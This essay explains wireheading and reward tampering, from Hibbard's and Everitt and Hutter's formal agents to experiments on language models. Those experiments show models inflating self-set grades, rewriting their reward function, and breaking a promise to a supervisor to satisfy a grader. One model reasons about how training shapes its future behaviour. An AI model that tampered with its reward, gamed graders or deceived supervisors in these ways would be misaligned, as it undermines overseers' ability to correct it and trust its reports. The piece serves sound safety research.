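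### Scoring the model instead of the sensors

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a remedy almost immediately. His *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an agent that first infers a model of its environment from experience and then scores the state of affairs in that model. He arrived at this by thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He wanted them to be happy and judged from his mental model that they were. A false model would make it harder to look after them, so he had a reason to avoid one.

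This is Soares's world rule, worked out for an agent that has to learn its model. Let $h$ be the history of everything the agent has done and observed, and $q$ the model that best explains this history, taking into account how plausible the model was beforehand. Let $z$ be one possible course of events that the agent can't observe directly, such as how many stamps were really in the inventory at each step. The score of a history is then an average over these possibilities:

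$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

After option C, the robot's history contains both a report of 1,000 stamps and its own decision to have the sensors rigged. A good model will predict that rigged sensors report 1,000 whatever is in the inventory, so it will assign nearly all the probability to an empty inventory, and the score will be close to zero. If the history contained only observations, the robot couldn't tell a rigged 1,000 from a real one. This is why Hibbard insists that the score must also depend on actions, and it is what the person in the thread meant by saying the AI would remember.

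The remedy stops the robot from choosing to be deceived, but somebody else can still deceive it. If the experimenter secretly rigs the sensors, the robot will believe in stamps that aren't there. Hibbard doesn't consider this a special weakness, because a bad model also causes simpler disasters than wireheading. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

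Five years later, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the two kinds of agent side by side. In their set-up, a judge looks at the true state of the world, $s$, and gives it an honest score. The agent never sees this score. It sees only an observed reward, $r$, which is the same number unless the agent has tampered with its sensors. If $B$ stands for the agent's beliefs, then the two agents value an action as follows:

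$$\text{Reward agent:}\quad V(a)=\sum_{s,r} B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r$$

$$\text{Utility agent:}\quad V(a)=\sum_{s} B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

Here $u(s)$ is the value that the agent's goal gives to state $s$. The observed reward appears only in the first formula, so the utility agent gains nothing by changing it. Everitt and Hutter's example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose it expects to win 60% of its games and lose the rest, so that playing honestly is worth 0.2. Suppose also that it would forfeit the game if it stopped to rig its sensors. The reward agent values rigging at 1 and does it, while the utility agent values it at −1 and plays chess. They add that only the reward agent would enter Nozick's experience machine.

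Everitt and Hutter also suggest a compromise, an agent that treats reward as evidence about what its judge values. Such an agent could still cheat by manufacturing evidence, so they forbid any action for which the agent's prediction of what its sensor will report differs from its prediction of what an honest judge would say. Suppose the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the agent doesn't know which positions are good. It will assign a probability of one third to each reward an honest judge could give, but it will be certain that a rigged sensor will report 1. Because these predictions disagree, the agent can't rig the sensor, and nobody has to list the forbidden tricks in advance. For this to work, the two predictions must agree whenever the sensors are not rigged, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to guarantee that.

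Later work separates the ways of cheating more carefully. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tampering with the program that calculates the reward, or with its output, from tampering with the information that goes into the program. Option B in the counter test resembles the first kind, and option C is the second. The paper also notes that Hibbard had shown how to avoid the delusion box only in specific cases, and Hibbard himself said he had two examples and no general proof.

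### What counts as a stamp?

Somebody has to supply the $u$ in the utility agent's formula, and Everitt and Hutter write that "the problem, of course, is how to specify" it. The LessWrong commenter who accused Soares of skipping the unfinished work was complaining about the same problem.

Specifying a goal is easy if the programmer writes the model, as in chess, because the programmer knows which part of it represents checkmate. But a machine that learns its own model might represent stamps somewhere nobody can find, or not represent them at all. Everitt and Hutter warn that this is especially likely with neural networks, whose internal states are hard to read. Hibbard proposes giving the machine specifications, such as descriptions and pictures, and having it search its model for something that matches. If it finds no match, it fails or keeps searching. He expected this to work for machines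 in the physical world, since their designers know roughly what is in it.

A bad match could be worse than no match at all. Suppose the designer uses ten thousand photographs to specify what a stamp is, and the machine settles on "whatever looks like this to a camera". Then it can get a high score by holding a picture of stamps in front of its lens. It is still following the world rule, but its goal is now about what the camera sees, so it behaves as if it followed the sensor rule.

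Even a good definition of a stamp will be slightly wrong. Hibbard concedes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that a learned model is only an approximation, so a goal computed from it only approximates what the designers intended. A definition that misjudges one object in a million is good enough for an ordinary collector, but not for Hay's device, which examines every possible plan and picks the one with the highest count. If some easily made scrap of paper counts as a stamp, the device will find it and fill the world with scraps. That is no better for people than a world filled with stamps, so the difficulty of specifying stamps is not a reason to feel safe.

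Researchers at MIRI, where Soares worked, regarded the problem as unsolved. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe how an agent told to get high output from a reward-issuing box will try to hack the box. If the agent instead runs its predictions through the box as it is now, the box gives any plan to hack it a low score. They find it striking that researchers can try one safeguard after another on a reward-seeking agent without success, then make this one change "and the problem vanishes".

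The remaining problem is which goal to give the machine. If the goal is to give humans what they want, the machine has to identify humans, and Demski and Garrabrant cite a 2018 paper by Soares, not the stamp story, on how merely decent object recognition could lead back to wireheading. Even if the machine identifies humans correctly, the easiest way to meet the goal might still be to give everyone a drug that makes them want only the drug. A goal of collecting stamps avoids this last problem because stamps have no preferences to tamper with.

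In Demski and Garrabrant's terms, the agent needs a stable pointer to value, a way of referring to what people care about that doesn't also give it a reason to corrupt whatever it refers to. One idea they discuss is to get feedback about each situation from a different situation, so that a rigged sensor isn't used to evaluate its own rigging. The robot would then learn whether rigged sensors are any good from someone outside the situation who can see that the inventory is empty.

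## Whether trained AI systems resemble the robot

Soares's robot collects stamps because somebody wrote the world rule into its program, but developers don't write a goal into a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training process changes them little by little. The model first learns to predict text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task and a grader (a person, another model, or a program that runs tests) scores the attempt. The training process uses this score, called the reward, to strengthen or weaken whatever behaviour led to it.

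A simple version of the update is:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the model gives response $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. The last factor is the direction that makes this response more likely. The parameters move in that direction if the reward is above the average and in the opposite direction if it is below.

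The reward only scales a change made to the model after it responds, so the model never has to observe the reward. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner, by contrast, observed its reward at every step. A language model could go through training without representing reward at all, much as people come to like pizza without having heard of dopamine.

### Turner's argument and his revision

In 2022, many people in AI safety expected a very capable AI trained in this way to pursue reward itself. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it probably wouldn't. He used a definition equivalent to the counter test, calling an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

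He imagined somebody training an AI by pressing a button that updates its network whenever it puts trash in a can. The network is processing trash and cans at the time, so the updates strengthen the links between seeing trash and picking it up. Later the AI learns that the button causes the updates. It could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of updates. It can also predict that pressing the button would train it to press again, and that it would then put away less trash. An AI that cares about putting trash away therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

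Training selects for high reward, but Turner argued that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so it need not produce agents that want reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

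Training also can't strengthen behavior that never occurs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked how training small language models changed traits that were merely correlated with reward. Positively correlated traits became more common and negatively correlated ones became rarer, but a trait that no response displayed couldn't change.

Turner accepted that reward-seeking could arise if an agent already thought about reward. For example, someone who bites into a pizza thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" will have that thought reinforced. But he expected an AI to acquire other goals first, because early in training it wouldn't know what reward was.

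Turner has since withdrawn this part of the argument. Language models read a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, some of it about AIs that chase reward. They already have the concept, so they can have thoughts about reward from the beginning, which training can reinforce. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, chooses to interfere with its reward signal rather than do the task. A model that hard-codes the answers to a programming test wouldn't count, because it exploits a badly specified task and leaves the reward mechanism alone.

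### One accidental press

A very simple learner shows why the counter test is harder to read once training is involved. The learner keeps one number for each action, its estimate $V$ of what the action pays, and picks the action with the highest number. After each action it moves the estimate halfway towards the reward it got:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \tfrac{1}{2}(r - V)$$

So far the agent has earned reward only for taking stamps, at 1 per stamp, so it values taking a stamp at 1. It has never pressed the button that raises its counter, and it values doing so at 0. Given a choice between the two, it takes the stamp, as Soares's robot would. Then it presses the button by accident and receives a reward of 10.

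| | Value of stamp | Value of button | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any press | 1 | 0 | Stamp |
| After one accidental press | 1 | 5 | Button |
| After a second press | 1 | 7.5 | Button |

The learner's choice reverses, but it hasn't lost a goal about the world, because it never had one. It has no world model and makes no predictions about stamps. It passed the counter test only because the button had not yet given it a reward.

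Pressing the button doesn't show that a system follows the counter rule, either. Suppose that after the accidental press, the experimenter disconnects the button and tells the system so. A robot that follows the counter rule and believes the experimenter stops at once, because it now predicts no increase. Our learner can't use the explanation. It presses three more times, while the value of the button falls from 5 to 2.5, 1.25 and finally 0.625, before returning to stamps. So a good way to tell a habit from a goal is to change what the agent believes about the consequences, without giving it any new reward, and see whether its choice changes.

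The learner is also likely to press the button by accident. If it picks one of the two actions at random on an average of one turn in ten, its chance of avoiding the button for 100 turns is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. To prevent such accidents, Turner proposed keeping the button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing the button would do to it. That might protect an AI that already cares about stamps or trash, but this learner would still press the button once it got the chance.

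### What else training might produce

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thinks Turner's essay did harm. He argues that its claims apply only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and that readers wrongly extend them to humans and language models. He thinks both do optimise reward, and that this is why Claude and similar models engage in reward hacking, getting high scores in ways their developers didn't intend.

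Turner's essay includes a point in Branwen's favour. When an AI trains on many different tasks, training reinforces a trick for solving mazes only in mazes, but it could reinforce thinking about what earns reward in every task. Turner answered that training selects just as strongly for simply doing the rewarded activities. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to methods like the update above, which don't plan ahead. Developers do use such methods on language models, but the resulting network may plan ahead anyway, so one can't infer what it pursues from the type of method. Branwen has granted that either type of method may produce a system that optimises reward or one that doesn't. The two therefore disagree mainly about what actual systems have learned.

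*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes a more general case about AIs that want whatever makes training keep them, or something close to it, which it calls fitness-seekers. Reward-seeking is plausible because it is one simple goal that works on every task. An AI that earned reward only to serve some distant goal would need an extra step of reasoning, which might weaken if training never required it. But reward on the current task is only one such goal. An AI could instead care only about the reward that follows its current action, or want developers to deploy it, even if that meant getting less reward.

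Redwood Research suggests an "honest test" that is close to Soares's counter test. Developers give the AI real control over its own training inside a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about its current reward should do so, even if the developers then scrap it. But the test works only if the AI believes the offer, as Soares's robot did, and it may suspect that the developers will interrupt it. An AI that wants to be deployed would decline because accepting would look bad, so declining doesn't show that an AI cares about its task.

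In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes gives a reason to expect trained desires to drift towards the reward signal. He considers a type of AI that nobody has built yet, in which one algorithm learns about the world while another keeps adjusting the AI's desires to fit its reward. The longer the second algorithm runs, the more closely the desires match the reward, including any mistakes in how the programmers defined it. If praise from humans counts as reward, the AI may learn to want praise that it has extorted. The value of the button in the example above rises towards 10 in the same way.

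Byrnes also describes how this can fail to happen. He has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AI that understands its own training could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires. Programmers could also stop adjusting the AI's desires, but an AI whose desires stopped developing early might apply them badly to new situations. He and Turner disagree largely about whether the AI discovers how good the button is before it has goals worth protecting and enough foresight to protect them.

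Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Turner that an AI doesn't necessarily want its reward, but they don't find this reassuring. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow modern AIs rather than design them, and that training produces goals nobody chose. Natural selection gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, but humans later invented sweeteners that contain almost none, such as sucralose, which nobody would have predicted from watching our ancestors eat fruit.

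A robot trained on stamps could similarly end up wanting small pieces of paper with perforated edges. It would follow a version of the world rule and refuse every increase in its counter, but it would abandon stamps once it found a machine for perforating paper. The counter test can't detect this because neither option offers the robot anything it wants more than a stamp. The sweetener example proves that such a difference can arise, but not how large it will be in AI. Unlike natural selection, developers can look at what they are getting and change the training.

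So far these arguments are mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Habits and failures to learn

Some experiments let a model set its own reward, which is the closest equivalent to letting the robot change its own counter. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarise news. In one condition, the models graded their own answers and the grade became the reward. In another, they still graded their own answers, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

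When the models' own grades set the reward for summaries, their average grade exceeded their average accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the grades didn't affect the reward, the gap was about 0.55. Part of that smaller gap comes from the strict accuracy measure, which scores a summary by how many words it shares with a reference, so even a good summary rarely gets close to 1. The difference between the two gaps is better evidence, and it shows that control over reward inflated the grades.

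This is evidence of a habit. The training rewarded high grades directly, so it strengthened the models' tendency to write them, just as the accidental press strengthened the tendency to press. Africa and Ting didn't change what the models believed about the effect of a grade, so we can't tell whether the models wrote high grades *in order to* get reward. Mistral kept an accuracy of about 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so the habit didn't always displace the task.

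Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, got a result that looks much more like wireheading. The agents moved around a small grid where they had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three artificial needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors, and they earned reward for relieving them. If $D$ is the sum of the squares of the three needs, each step pays the amount by which $D$ falls. Over a whole attempt, the steps in between cancel out:

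$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\dots+(D_{T-1}-D_T)=D_0-D_T$$

Each need starts at 0.5, so the total reward for relieving needs can never exceed $3\times0.5^2=0.75$. Reaching the goal gives additional reward. Metoyer then added an action that sets all the needs to zero. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it.

The agents would have earned more reward by finishing the task. Metoyer calculated that an agent which resets its needs once or twice and then reaches the goal earns at least 1.46 on every layout checked, about twice what it could earn without reaching the goal. But the agents' choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings they used the reset action less often than a random agent would. Metoyer attributes the result to a failure of learning, so it isn't evidence that the agents had a goal of feeling satisfied, or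 any other goal, or much of a habit. A small penalty of 0.1 per reset was enough for all 20 runs in one setting to learn the task.

The same thing happened in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), where an automated search had chosen the reward for relief. The agents solved the task in all 20 runs when they had no reset action, and in 4 of 20 when they had one.

Denison and colleagues found more direct tampering in 2024. They trained language models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on, and some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened in fewer than one in a hundred trials and after an artificial sequence of training tasks. Cheating can evidently spread from one kind of task to another, but a model that tampers this rarely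 is far from being a reward optimiser in Turner's sense.

### Changing what a model believes about reward

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran the kind of test that the simple learner would fail. They trained copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts, about what graders reward. None of the documents showed an AI acting on this information. The researchers then checked whether the training changed the model's behavior.

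If a model reads that graders like single quotation marks in code, it might infer that users like them too and use them to please users. To rule this out, one copy of the model read documents in which the grader and another party had opposite preferences, and a second copy read documents with those preferences swapped. If the model follows the grader's preferences in both versions, it isn't just trying to please the other party.

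They applied this to several checkpoints (saved copies from different stages of training) of OpenAI's o3, none of which had received safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its work only by breaking the promise. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one rewarding finished work and the other wanting honesty. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

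| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Preferences about coding style showed a similar trend. As training progressed, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or EU law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

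A fixed habit can't explain this, because the documents changed the models' behaviour without any reward. The late checkpoint used its beliefs about reward to decide what to do, so reward-seeking is the best explanation. The evidence is limited to one training run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

The experiment still isn't a counter test, because nobody offered the model a higher score with no work attached. The grader required finished code and the model produced it, so we don't know whether it would have preferred the higher score to completing the task. Counting how much reward a model earns wouldn't settle the matter either, because a reward-seeker can be wrong about what is rewarded. OpenAI describes how a model may recognise a safety test but conclude that the test rewards obeying every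 instruction, when the intended behaviour is to refuse dangerous ones.

### Reward as a means

Højmark and colleagues point out that their method can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. The difference matters because a model that wants reward only as a means would stop pleasing graders once they could no longer affect what it cares about.

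Apollo Research has found reasoning that would fit such a model. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) examines a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In tests that mentioned neither training nor future models, GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that its answers might be used as training data. It sometimes reasoned, for instance, that bad behaviour now could be reinforced and become more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during training.

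In its reasoning, GLM-5.3 treated reward roughly as Turner describes it, as something that changes an AI. This is evidence that a model can treat reward as a way to shape what later models do, but occasional written thoughts don't establish that this is its usual motive.

A stamp-collecting robot that reasoned like this could fail the counter test because it wants stamps. Suppose it believes that its trainers reward pressing the button and will retrain low-scoring robots to collect bottle caps. It predicts that taking the stamp will get it one stamp now and none later, while pressing will get it none now but a hundred later, provided that one press doesn't turn it into a habitual button-presser. Under the world rule, it therefore presses. To find out why it pressed, the experimenter could repeat the offer and promise that this time the score won't affect its training. A robot that wants stamps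 should take the stamp if it believes the promise, whereas one that wants the number for its own sake will press again.
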